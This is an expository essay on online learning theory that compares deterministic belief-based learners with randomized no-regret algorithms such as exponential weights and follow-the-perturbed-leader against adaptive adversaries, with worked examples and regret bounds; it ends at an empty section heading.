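# Deterministic Belief-Based Learners and Randomized No-Regret Algorithms Against Adaptive Adversaries

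## Learners, adversaries and regret

Online learning is the study of agents who make decisions repeatedly and see the data that would have helped with each one only after making it. Examples include an investor who picks a stock every morning and a player who faces the same opponent in game after game. Sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads already use algorithms to make many such decisions, as Hartline notes in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

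Such an agent can be a belief-based learner or a no-regret algorithm. A belief-based learner uses past data to form a belief about the next round, then plays a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. It is usually deterministic, so anyone who knows its rule and the history can compute its next action. A no-regret algorithm needs no such belief. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the history, so that its average shortfall against the best single action goes to zero over time, whatever the opponent does. The difference matters most when the opponent can predict the agent's behavior. It also divides people who think an agent should be Bayesian (hold probabilities, update them on evidence and maximize expected payoff) from people who want worst-case guarantees.

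### The repeated decision

The standard model has K actions and T rounds. In each round, every action has a payoff between 0 and 1. The learner picks an action without knowing that round's payoffs, earns the payoff of that action, and then receives feedback. Under full feedback, it learns what every action would have earned, as an investor can look up the closing price of every stock. Under bandit feedback, it learns only the payoff of the action it picked, so it must use some rounds to try actions it knows little about. The theory starts with full feedback because it removes this problem.

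The payoffs can come from the weather, a market or another player. In a game, the opponent's move determines what each of the learner's actions would earn in that round. Many computer scientists, including Slivkins (2019) in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, use costs instead of payoffs. A cost of c corresponds to a payoff of 1 − c, so the regret is the same.

### Regret

Regret is the total payoff of the best single action in hindsight minus the learner's own total. If u_t(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, and a_t is the action the learner took, then

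$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t).$$

In a five-round game with two actions, A and B, the learner always plays the action with the higher total payoff so far and breaks ties in favour of A.

| Round | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Learner plays | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
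| 5 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | | 3 |

Always playing A would have earned 4, and the learner earned 3, so its regret is 1, or 0.2 per round. The important property is how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it keeps growing by 0.2 per round, regret is linear in T. It reaches 2,000 after 10,000 rounds, and the average stays at 0.2. If regret grows like the square root of T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and the average approaches zero. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret divided by T goes to zero on every sequence of payoffs.

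The best fixed action is a modest benchmark, and a player who switches actions can beat it. Taking B in round 1 and A afterwards would have earned 5, for a regret of −1. Theorists use a fixed action because a benchmark that can switch every round is too demanding. If a coin toss decides in each round which of two actions yields 1 and which yields 0, the best sequence of actions earns T over T rounds, but no learner can expect more than T/2. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing each action, wherever it was played, with the best alternative for those rounds.

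Regret analysis also assumes that every mistake is recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a learner with vanishing average regret may still make arbitrarily many costly mistakes, so the guarantee is inadequate where a single mistake is fatal.

### Belief as counting

The learner in the table used follow-the-leader, a rule that picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. The rule is not defined in terms of beliefs, but a certain kind of Bayesian would have made the same choices.

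Suppose this Bayesian assumes that each action pays 1 with some fixed but unknown probability, independently in every round, and initially treats all values of that probability as equally likely. If an action has paid s times in n rounds, then by Bayes's rule the probability that it pays in the next round is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is its success rate after adding one success and one failure to the record. Before round 3, A has paid once in two rounds and B twice, so the estimates are 2/4 and 3/4, and the Bayesian plays B. Before round 5, the estimates are 4/6 for A and 3/6 for B, so the Bayesian plays A. Under full feedback, n is the same for every action, so the action with the highest estimate is the one with the highest total.

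The same arithmetic applies to opponents in games. The usual prior over an opponent's mixture of moves is the Dirichlet distribution, which acts as a set of imaginary starting counts, one for each move. Each time the opponent moves, the learner adds one to that move's count. Expected payoff depends on the opponent's unknown probabilities only through their averages, so the learner can best-respond as if the opponent played each move in proportion to its updated count. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) uses this as a fast, exact method for games in which both sides see everything. The method fails in poker because the learner sees the bet but not the cards behind it, and so does not know which count to raise.

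With the imaginary counts set to zero, this is fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the observed frequencies of the opponent's past moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time. Let paper and scissors make up 20% each, and score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Paper then has an expected payoff of 0.7, rock 0.5 and scissors 0.3, so the learner plays paper. These expected payoffs are also the averages that each move would have earned over the past rounds:

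$$\sum_j \frac{C_j}{n}\, u(a,j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} u(a, j_t),$$

where C_j is the number of times the opponent has played move j, and j_t is the move in round t. Best-responding to the frequencies therefore means playing the leader. The method is "fictitious" because each player acts as if the others had a fixed strategy, while in fact they adapt too.

The Bayesian learner nearly matches follow-the-leader, but uneven starting counts favor some actions and can change its choice while the totals are close. More important, the match comes from the belief that the opponent's moves are independent draws, not from Bayes's rule itself. A Bayesian who suspects that the opponent alternates, imitates or predicts would look for patterns in the order of the moves, which counts don't record.

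Slivkins shows that if payoffs are independent draws from fixed distributions, as the learner believes, then playing the action with the best average so far keeps regret to the order of √(T log(KT)). This is close to the best possible, since no rule can do better than the order of √T.

### Why a Bayesian need not randomize

In round 5, the Bayesian expects a payoff of 0.67 from A and 0.50 from B. Playing A with probability q and B otherwise has an expected payoff of 0.67q + 0.50(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. In general, a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of the expected payoffs of its actions, so no mixture can do better than the best single action. Randomizing among actions that tie for best doesn't lower the expected payoff, but giving any probability to a worse action does.

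Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, applies this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who thinks all three moves equally likely has the same expected payoff whether or not they randomize. A player who thinks rock even slightly more likely than the others does strictly better with paper than with any lottery. Randomizing has no advantage over many rounds either, because a randomized plan is a lottery over deterministic plans, at least one of which does as well under the player's beliefs.

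The argument assumes, as Icard states explicitly, that the state of the world does not depend on which lottery the agent chose. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors learns the lottery before moving, any single move loses for certain and earns 0, while the even mixture earns 0.5 on average against every reply. The value of a mixture is then no longer the average of the values of its parts. An opponent may also predict moves from past play, without access to the player's plans. A goalkeeper who notices that the kicker went right three times in a row may dive right, the kicker may foresee this and go left, and the goalkeeper may foresee that as well. An opponent who can reconstruct a player's latest best guess can exploit a player who always acts on it.

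The essay *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* treats any proof that noise improves an algorithm as suspect, but it recommends random play in rock-paper-scissors against a smarter opponent who knows how the player chooses. The random player still wins only a third of the time, but the opponent can no longer gain by being smarter. So an expected-payoff maximizer can have reason to randomize if it believes that its opponent reacts to its rule. The counting Bayesian instead believes that its opponent's moves are independent draws, and it remains predictable however often it loses.

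The case against randomizing holds for agents who can remember their whole history, but randomizing can help agents with limited memory. In Icard's example, an agent with only two internal states must tell a coin that lands heads 99% of the time from one that lands heads 90% of the time. After 500 tosses, the best deterministic agent of this size does barely better than chance, while one that switches states at random is right at least 77% of the time.

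### What the opponent knows

Theorists call the source of the payoffs the adversary, even when no one is trying to harm the learner, because a guarantee against every adversary holds for every sequence of payoffs. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the adversary is allowed to know.

An oblivious adversary may know the learner's rule, but it fixes the payoffs of all rounds before play begins. An adaptive adversary sees the learner's past actions before it sets the next payoffs. In Slivkins's example, a seller discounts a new product and buyers who grow to like it later pay the full price, so the seller's earlier choice changes what later choices earn. Neither adversary sees the random draw that determines the learner's current action.

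An oblivious adversary must fix all payoffs before play begins, but this is no disadvantage against a deterministic rule that it knows. It can compute the learner's first action, assign that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1, feed these payoffs into the rule to find the second action, and continue this way to round T. The learner then earns 0 in every round. An adaptive adversary could do no better, because the oblivious adversary can compute in advance every action that the adaptive one would observe.

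Randomizing can prevent an adversary from computing the learner's next action. If the learner plays each of two actions with probability one half, and the adversary gives a payoff of 1 to one action and 0 to the other, the learner's expected payoff is 0.5 whichever action gets the 1. A learner that draws its noise once, before the first round, has a no-regret guarantee only for payoffs fixed in advance, because an adaptive adversary can infer the noise from the learner's actions. Hartline notes that drawing fresh noise in every round restores the guarantee against adaptive adversaries.

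Finally, suppose the opponent also sees the current draw. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* describes a case in which the learner and whoever sets the payoffs each get a copy of the same string of quantum random bits. The learner acts as before but loses its guarantee, because the opponent can again put a 0 on the chosen action every time. No rule, random or deterministic, can keep regret low against such an opponent. The essay correctly concludes that the opponent's ignorance of the draw protects the learner, not better predictions. A designer therefore has to keep the random numbers secret, since a randomized rule is as exposed as a deterministic one if they leak.

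Regret is also harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary. It compares the learner's earnings with what the best fixed action would have earned on the payoffs that occurred, but the adversary might have set different payoffs if the learner had played that action throughout. In Slivkins's example, arm 2 looks consistently better to a learner who always plays arm 1, yet arm 1 might have looked better to a learner who always played arm 2. He defends the measure for cases in which the learner hardly affects what the best action earns, and as a tool for proving results about games. Policy regret is an alternative measure that accounts for how the adversary would have reacted.

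### Two standards of performance

A Bayesian judges a rule by its average performance under a prior, a probability distribution over the payoff sequences that might occur. The best rule has the highest expected total payoff, and by the averaging argument some deterministic rule always attains it. The worst-case standard uses no prior. It judges a rule by its largest expected regret on any payoff sequence, where the expectation is only over the learner's own random draws. The minimax regret is the smallest worst-case expected regret that any rule can guarantee.

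A Bayesian average is only as good as its prior, and a sensible prior over a clever opponent is hard to write down. Icard remarks that a penalty taker has no time to work out a strategy that reliably beats one half, while a coin flip secures one half at once. A worst-case bound does not show how a rule performs on the sequences that occur in practice. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* gives the example of two rules with proven limits of 1,000 and 100 errors that may both make 8 in practice. The essay predicts that deterministic versions will beat randomized ones on ordinary problems, where the environment is "usually not an adversarial telepath". That is plausible for weather or images, but it leaves open how to handle goalkeepers, traders and other opponents who study the learner.

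Hartline adds a technical argument for worst-case guarantees that applies even when there is no adversary. Under bandit feedback, a learner can estimate the payoffs it did not see and give the estimates to a full-feedback algorithm. Because the estimates depend on the learner's own changing probabilities, they are not independent draws from one distribution, even if the true payoffs are. The full-feedback algorithm's guarantee therefore still applies if it covers every sequence, but not if it covers only independent draws.

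Hartline describes follow-the-leader as optimal when payoffs are drawn independently from one distribution, and as a complete failure when an adversary chooses them.

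## Follow-the-leader against a sequence built to defeat it

Two actions are enough to show how follow-the-leader fails against an adversary. In round 1, action 1 has a payoff of 0 and action 2 has a payoff of 1/2. From round 2 on, the payoffs of actions 1 and 2 alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The learner has no leader to follow in round 1 and starts with action 1.

| Round | Total of action 1 before the round | Total of action 2 before the round | Learner plays | Payoff of action 1 | Payoff of action 2 | Learner earns |
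|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 5/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The half point in round 1 prevents ties. From then on, the action that has just paid leads by half a point, so the learner chooses it and earns nothing in the next round. After 10,000 rounds the learner has earned 0, while action 1 has earned 5,000 by paying in every even round and action 2 has earned 4,999.5. Regret is 5,000, or half a point per round, and this average doesn't fall as the game gets longer.

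Breaking ties with a coin toss helps only a little. Suppose action 2 earns a full point in round 1, so that the totals are level before every odd round. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, treat this case as guessing the next symbol of 0101…. The rule of guessing whichever symbol has been more frequent so far, with a coin toss when the counts are level, is wrong 75% of the time, while always guessing the same symbol is wrong 50% of the time. They attribute the gap to the rule's sudden jump from tossing a coin when the counts are level to guessing the leading symbol with certainty after one more observation.

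The counting Bayesian of the previous section does no better on this version of the sequence if it breaks ties in favor of action 1. Before round 10,000, action 2 has scored in 5,000 of 9,999 rounds, so the Bayesian chooses it, expecting 5,001/10,001 of a point, or slightly more than half, and gets nothing. Over the whole game it expects about 5,000 points and gets none. It can't detect the problem from its counts, because they show each action scoring about half the time, as a fair coin would, and don't include how often an action scored when the learner chose it.

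### Every deterministic rule has such a sequence

The adversary of the previous section, which gives 0 to the action that a deterministic rule is about to choose and 1 to every other action, holds any such rule to 0 over T rounds. With K actions, it hands out K − 1 points per round, or T(K − 1) in all, so the K actions have an average total of T(K − 1)/K. The best action has at least the average, and therefore

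$$R_T \ge T\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With two actions, this is half a point per round, and with ten actions it is 0.9.

The bound is also exact. A rule that ignores the payoffs and cycles through the actions plays each of them T/K times (if K divides T). Compared with any particular action, it loses nothing in the rounds when it plays that action and at most 1 in each of the others, so its regret is at most T(1 − 1/K). Therefore no deterministic rule, even one that learns from the data, has lower worst-case regret than this fixed rotation.

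Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, credit the impossibility argument to the information theorist Thomas Cover, who presented his work on predicting binary sequences at a Prague conference in 1965 and published it in 1967. In Cover's problem, the learner guesses each bit of an arbitrary sequence and is compared with the better of two fixed guesses, always 0 and always 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (1998), in *On Prediction of Individual Sequences*, describe his paper as the first study of minimax regret in such a game, meaning the smallest worst-case number of excess mistakes any learner can achieve. Cover showed that for a randomized learner this is about 0.4√T when the number of rounds, T, is large. Over 10,000 rounds that is about 40 expected excess mistakes, compared with 5,000 for the best deterministic rule. For 100 rounds, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi calculate that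 some randomized strategy makes at most 5 more mistakes in expectation than the better fixed guess, and every strategy makes at least 3 more on some sequence.

### A richer prior

A Bayesian may reply that the learner merely had a poor prior. A learner that considered alternation possible would have recognized the pattern in the first sequence within a few rounds.

To test this, suppose the Bayesian believes that each round's winner, the action that pays more, may depend on the previous winner. It now keeps one record for rounds that followed a win by action 1 and another for rounds that followed a win by action 2. It estimates probabilities from each record as before and still settles ties in favor of action 1. On the sequence in the first table, this learner earns nothing in rounds 1 and 3. By the end of round 3, it has seen action 1 win after action 2 and action 2 win after action 1. It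 earns 1 in every later round, for a total of 9,998. The best fixed action earns 5,000, so regret is −4,998.

The adversary then runs the new rule and contradicts it.

| Round | Previous winner | Past wins of actions 1 and 2 after that winner | Learner plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
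| 5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |

From round 4 on, the winners repeat the block 2, 2, 1, 1. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner earns nothing and action 2 wins 5,001 times, so regret is 5,001. A learner that looks at the last two winners would learn this pattern quickly, but the same procedure defeats it with a sequence that eventually repeats the block 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2.

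When a Bayesian picks the action it thinks more likely to win and loses, it had given the actual winner a probability of at most one half. Each loss therefore at least halves the prior probability of the sequence so far. If the prior gave the full sequence a probability p, the Bayesian loses at most log₂(1/p) rounds. For example, if p is 1%, it loses at most 6 rounds, however long the game. A Bayesian that loses all T rounds must have given the sequence a prior probability of 2^−T or less, which is why its losses to a sequence built to defeat it never end.

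The Bayesian's reply is true but doesn't help. There are 2^T possible sequences of winners and their probabilities add up to 1, so every prior gives some sequence a probability of 2^−T or less. An opponent who knows the prior can find such a sequence. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) concludes that a forecaster needs assumptions, either about the data or about the predictors it competes with. Without them, it can do no better than give both outcomes equal probability in every round. Using regret is an assumption of the second kind, since the learner only has to match the best fixed action.

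A designer also cannot prevent this failure by giving the learner every pattern that a computer could produce. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* notes that each computable sequence has a predictor that can learn it, and that even very simple predictors can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. But no computable predictor can learn them all, because a program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each guess, and the resulting sequence is computable too.

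Learning patterns is still worthwhile when a predictor also randomizes. Feder and colleagues construct a predictor that keeps separate counts for different recent histories, looks further back as the data grow, and randomizes when the counts are nearly level. On every binary sequence, its long-run error rate is no worse than that of the best predictor with a fixed, finite memory. Using longer histories lets it compete with this benchmark, which is harder to match than a fixed guess, and randomizing lets it do so on every sequence.

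### The weighted majority vote

Deterministic rules can still offer a weaker guarantee. The best-known such rule is Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which combines the advice of N experts, who may be people, models or fixed rules. In each round, every expert recommends one of two actions. The correct action has a payoff of 1 and the other has a payoff of 0. Each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner takes the action whose supporters have the greater total weight. It then multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − ε, where ε is a number between 0 and 1/2.

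The weighted vote is also a belief-based learner. Suppose a Bayesian believes that one unknown expert, equally likely to be any of them, is right with a fixed probability q above one half, independently in each round. Each mistake then multiplies an expert's posterior probability by (1 − q)/q, relative to that of an expert who was right. If 1 − ε = (1 − q)/q, the Bayesian and the weighted vote always choose the same action.

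If the best expert makes L mistakes, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) bounds the learner's mistakes M by

$$M \le 2(1+\varepsilon)L + \frac{2\ln N}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof bounds the total weight, which starts at N. Whenever the learner errs, at least half of the total weight is on the wrong action, and that weight is multiplied by 1 − ε. So each mistake multiplies the total by at most 1 − ε/2, and after M mistakes the total is at most N(1 − ε/2)^M. The best expert's weight is (1 − ε)^L, which can't exceed the total, so (1 − ε)^L ≤ N(1 − ε/2)^M. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

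With ten experts, the best of whom makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, the best ε is about 0.05, and the learner makes at most about 2,190 mistakes. If the best expert makes 4,000 mistakes, the bound is about 8,400, which is worse than the 5,000 that coin flipping would average. Because the bound's leading term is 2L, it beats coin flipping only when the best expert errs in fewer than about a quarter of the rounds.

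No deterministic rule can remove the factor of two. The textbook proves this with two experts, one who always recommends the first action and another who always recommends the second. An adversary makes the learner wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes, and the learner makes at least twice as many. When the weights are evenly split, a deterministic rule must choose one action and can lose a full point, whereas a coin toss loses half a point on average. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) shows that the best randomized bound is half the best deterministic one, apart from negligible terms.

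The factor is as small as two only because the experts choose between two answers, so whenever the learner errs, experts holding at least half of the total weight err too. With K experts who each always recommend a different action, and only one wrong action per round, the learner can err in all T rounds while the best expert errs at most T/K times.

Cover's argument fails if one expert is perfect, because the adversary then can't contradict the learner forever. A learner that drops every expert after its first mistake and follows the majority of the rest loses at least half of the remaining experts each time it errs. With 1,000 experts, it makes at most nine mistakes. Chase and Mehalel consider deterministic rules the more natural choice in such cases. The guarantees of deterministic rules hold with certainty, and the adversary has no random numbers to discover.

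When no expert is perfect and feedback is poor, a deterministic learner can make far more than twice as many mistakes as a randomized one. Chase and Mehalel study learners who, like a spam filter, learn the truth only about messages they let through. An example with 10,000 messages in ten blocks of 1,000 illustrates their argument. Ten experts each recommend letting through all messages in a different block and nothing else, and an eleventh recommends blocking everything. Every message the filter lets through is spam. If the filter lets through more than 100 messages in every block, it makes more than 1,000 mistakes, while the eleventh expert may make none. If it lets through 100 or fewer in some block, the adversary can make the other 900 or more legitimate, and that block's expert is wrong at most 100 times. A deterministic filter can therefore make at least 900 mistakes when the best expert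 makes at most 100. With T messages and N experts, the randomized bound is 100 plus a constant multiple of √(T log N), and √(T log N) is about 155 here.

### Where following the leader is best

These results assume that an adversary chooses the payoffs with the learner's rule in mind. Kotłowski, in *On Minimaxity of Follow the Leader Strategy in the Stochastic Setting*, argues that real data are rarely adversarial and asks which rule is best when the payoffs are random. In this model, each action's payoff is 1 with its own fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise, independently across rounds and actions.

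For such payoffs, follow-the-leader with random tie-breaking is the minimax rule, meaning that no rule has a smaller worst-case expected regret over all sets of probabilities. Among rules that don't favor an action because of its label, it also has the lowest expected regret for every set of probabilities, not just the worst one. Such a rule can't do better even if it knows the probabilities but not which action has which. The comparison has to exclude rules that favor a label, because "always play action 1" has the highest expected payoff whenever action 1 is the best.

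The reason is easiest to see with two actions. Suppose that one pays with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, and the learner doesn't know which is which. If action 1 has paid d more times than action 2, the record is 1.5^d times as likely if action 1 is the better one. In general the factor is

$$\left(\frac{p(1-r)}{r(1-p)}\right)^{d},$$

where p is the higher probability and r the lower. The base is greater than 1 for every such pair, so the evidence always favors the leader and the learner doesn't need to know p or r. A lead of one gives odds of only 3 to 2, but these are the best odds available.

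In this example, follow-the-leader's expected loss is at most about 20 points more than that of always playing the better action, however long the game lasts. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, implies that the worse action is tied or ahead after t rounds with probability at most e^(−t/200). Summed over all rounds, this means follow-the-leader plays the worse action at most about 200 times in expectation, and each time adds 0.1 to the expected gap. On the alternating sequence, it lost 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. Kotłowski criticizes the known worst-case minimax algorithms because they have the same regret on every sequence and so can't take advantage of easy data.

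The optimality result fails when payoffs can lie strictly between 0 and 1, as Kotłowski shows with a two-round game. Action 1 always pays just under 1, while action 2 pays 1 half the time and almost 0 otherwise. Half the time, action 2 is slightly ahead after round 1, so the learner chooses it in round 2 and expects to earn about 1/2 less there than with action 1. Its average loss in round 2 is therefore about 1/4, while the minimax value is 1/8. Kotłowski's remedy replaces each observed payoff x with a coin toss that gives 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise, and then follows the leader on the tosses. So the minimax rule for these payoffs randomizes even though there is no opponent. Preliminary computations also suggest that follow-the-leader is not minimax when the payoffs of different actions in the same round are correlated.

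Full feedback also matters. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018) point out in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning* that a learner who sees only the payoff of the action it took can get stuck. Suppose two actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and the learner tries each once and then follows the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better action pays 0 on its trial and the worse one pays 1. The learner then never returns to the better action, because that action's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. The expected loss from this alone is 200 points over 10,000 rounds, and it grows in proportion to T.

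Belmega and colleagues describe a deterministic fix, the upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus to each action's average, with larger bonuses for actions tried less often. It achieves no regret when rewards are drawn independently, but an adversary who knows the rule can still hold its reward to zero.

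## Exponential weights and the perturbed leader

On the alternating sequence, follow-the-leader loses because a lead of half a point is enough to move it entirely from one action to the other. Exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, reacts to the same totals gradually. Before round t it gives each action a the weight e^(ηU), where U is the action's total payoff so far and η is a positive number called the learning rate. It then draws an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights:

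$$p_t(a) = \frac{e^{\eta U_{t-1}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\eta U_{t-1}(b)}}.$$

Hartline credits exponential weights to Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) and Freund and Schapire (1997). The learning rate η sets how strongly the learner favors actions that have performed better so far. At η = 0 the learner ignores past performance and picks every action with equal probability, and as η goes to infinity the algorithm becomes follow-the-leader.

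For a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions, the analysis below gives a recommended rate of about 0.0235. With that rate, the alternating sequence begins as follows.

| Round | Total of action 1 before the round | Total of action 2 before the round | Probability of action 1 | Payoff of action 1 | Payoff of action 2 | Learner's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.250 |
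| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.497 | 1 | 0 | 0.497 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.503 | 0 | 1 | 0.497 |
| 4 | 1 | 3/2 | 0.497 | 1 | 0 | 0.497 |
| 5 | 2 | 3/2 | 0.503 | 0 | 1 | 0.497 |

In every round after the first, the learner still chooses the wrong action slightly more often than not, with probability about 50.3%. Over 10,000 rounds its expected score is about 4,970 points, while action 1 earns 5,000, so its regret is about 30, compared with 5,000 for follow-the-leader.

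A higher rate does worse on the alternating sequence. At η = 1 the learner's expected score is only 0.378 points per round, and its regret is about 1,225. A lower rate does worse on other sequences. If action 1 earns 1 point in every round and action 2 earns nothing, a learner with η = 0.0235 needs 47 rounds to raise the probability of action 1 from 50% to 75%, and it loses about 30 points before it settles on action 1. Doubling the rate cuts this loss to 15 but raises the regret on the alternating sequence to 59.

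### Bounding the regret

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, W. Each of the K actions starts with weight 1, so W starts at K. The best action ends with weight e^(η·OPT), where OPT is its total payoff, so the final W is at least that large.

In round t, each action's weight grows by a factor of e^(ηu), where u is its payoff. The sum therefore grows by the average of these factors, weighted by the learner's probabilities:

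$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_a p_t(a)\, e^{\eta u_t(a)} \le e^{\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

Here m_t is the learner's expected payoff in round t. The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any random quantity between 0 and 1. The term η²/8 in the exponent is η²/2 times 1/4, the largest variance such a quantity can have.

Let A be the learner's expected total, the sum of all the m_t. Multiplying the growth factors of all T rounds gives

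$$e^{\eta\,\mathrm{OPT}} \le W_{T+1} \le K e^{\eta A + \eta^2 T/8},$$

and taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

$$\mathrm{OPT} - A \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The term (ln K)/η accounts for regret from learning slowly, and ηT/8 for regret from overreacting to noise. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln K / T), where the bound becomes √((T ln K)/2). *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives this derivation in terms of losses. For 10,000 rounds and two actions, the bound is 59 points, or 0.006 per round. At the tuned rate each term is 29.4, which explains why regret was about 30 on both the alternating sequence, where the learner only overreacts, and the steady sequence, where it only learns slowly.

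The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, so going from two actions to 1,000 raises it from 59 to 186. The tuned rate depends on T, which the learner may not know. The decreasing rate η_t = 2√(ln K / t) doesn't require knowing T and keeps regret below √(T ln K) after every round T, as Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018) note in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*. After 10,000 rounds with two actions, this bound is 83 points.

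The guarantee covers only the best fixed action. On the alternating sequence, the Bayesian who kept separate records for each previous winner earned 9,998 points, about twice what exponential weights earns. But the proof doesn't depend on what an action is, so the learner can add "do whatever this Bayesian would do" as a third option. With three options the bound is 74, so the learner's expected score on the alternating sequence is at least 9,924 points. On the sequence built to defeat the Bayesian, its expected score is within 74 points of the best fixed action's, while the Bayesian falls 5,001 behind. A designer can therefore use a promising but predictable model and limit the damage if an opponent has studied it.

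### No learner can guarantee much less

Suppose we set each action's payoff in each round to 1 or 0 by a separate fair coin toss. Every learner's expected total payoff is then T/2, but the best action in hindsight earns more by luck. Each action's total has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the largest of K such totals exceeds T/2 by about √((T ln K)/2) when T and K are large. Averaged over the coin tosses, every learner's expected regret is therefore about this large, so for each learner some payoff sequence makes it at least this large.

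This lower bound matches the upper bound, including the constant, when there are many rounds and many actions. With two actions there is a gap. For 10,000 rounds, Cover's minimax regret is about 40, while the bound for exponential weights is 59. The lower bound requires only uninformative payoffs, not an opponent, and it also applies to Bayesians.

### Following the perturbed leader

A learner can also randomize by adding noise to the totals and playing the leader. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, trace the idea to James Hannan's 1957 work and the simple modern proof to Kalai and Vempala. In the version below, the learner draws a separate random bonus for each action from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η, adds it to the action's total, and plays the action with the highest sum.

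The proof compares the learner with an imaginary player who always plays the action that will lead once the current round's payoffs are added. Without noise, this player never has positive regret. Suppose action a leads after round t. Before that round, a's total was at most the leader's, so the leading total rises by no more than a's payoff in round t, which the imaginary player earns. Over all rounds, the player therefore earns at least the final leading total, OPT. On the alternating sequence, it earns 9,999.5 points, while follow-the-leader, which plays the action that led before the current round, earns nothing.

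Noise can lower the imaginary player's payoff, because the player may now choose an action that leads only thanks to its bonus. Treating the bonuses as payoffs in an extra round before the game gives a bound on this loss. By the argument above, the imaginary player's total payoff, including the extra round, is at least the best action's real total plus that action's bonus. In the extra round, the player earns at most the largest bonus. The largest of K bonuses averages at most (1 + ln K)/η, and the best action's bonus averages 1/η, so the player's real payoff falls short of OPT by at most (ln K)/η on average.

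The last step shows that the real learner, who does not see the current round's payoffs, behaves almost like the imaginary player. Consider one action, and hold the other actions' bonuses fixed. The learner plays the action if its bonus Z exceeds some threshold m. Adding the current round's payoffs raises the threshold by at most 1, since other actions gain at most 1 and this one loses nothing. For an exponential distribution with mean 1/η,

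$$P(Z > m+1) \ge e^{-\eta}\, P(Z > m).$$

The imaginary player therefore chooses each action with at least e^(−η) times the learner's probability. It follows that the expected payoffs of the two players differ by at most η in any round. Adding the two costs gives

$$R_T \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta T,$$

which is 2√(T ln K) at the best rate, η = √(ln K / T). For 10,000 rounds and two actions, this is 167 points, almost three times the bound for exponential weights. On the alternating sequence the algorithm does much better than its bound. The bonuses average 120 points, so a lead of half a point hardly affects the choice, and the regret is about 21.

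Hartline notes that exponential weights is a version of the perturbed leader that draws its noise from a different distribution, the Gumbel distribution. Hutter and Poland prefer the perturbed leader because its analysis stays simple when the learning rate changes with the data, and because it extends to other decision problems.

They also use it with infinitely many experts, who can't all have the same starting weight. Each expert gets a handicap k, and the values e^(−k), which act like prior probabilities, add up to at most 1 over all experts. With a falling rate, the learner's regret against an expert with handicap k is at most (k + 2)√T. For an expert with a prior probability of one in a thousand, the bound is about 890 points over 10,000 rounds. A deterministic Bayesian who starts with the same prior has no such guarantee.

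### What an opponent can learn from past draws

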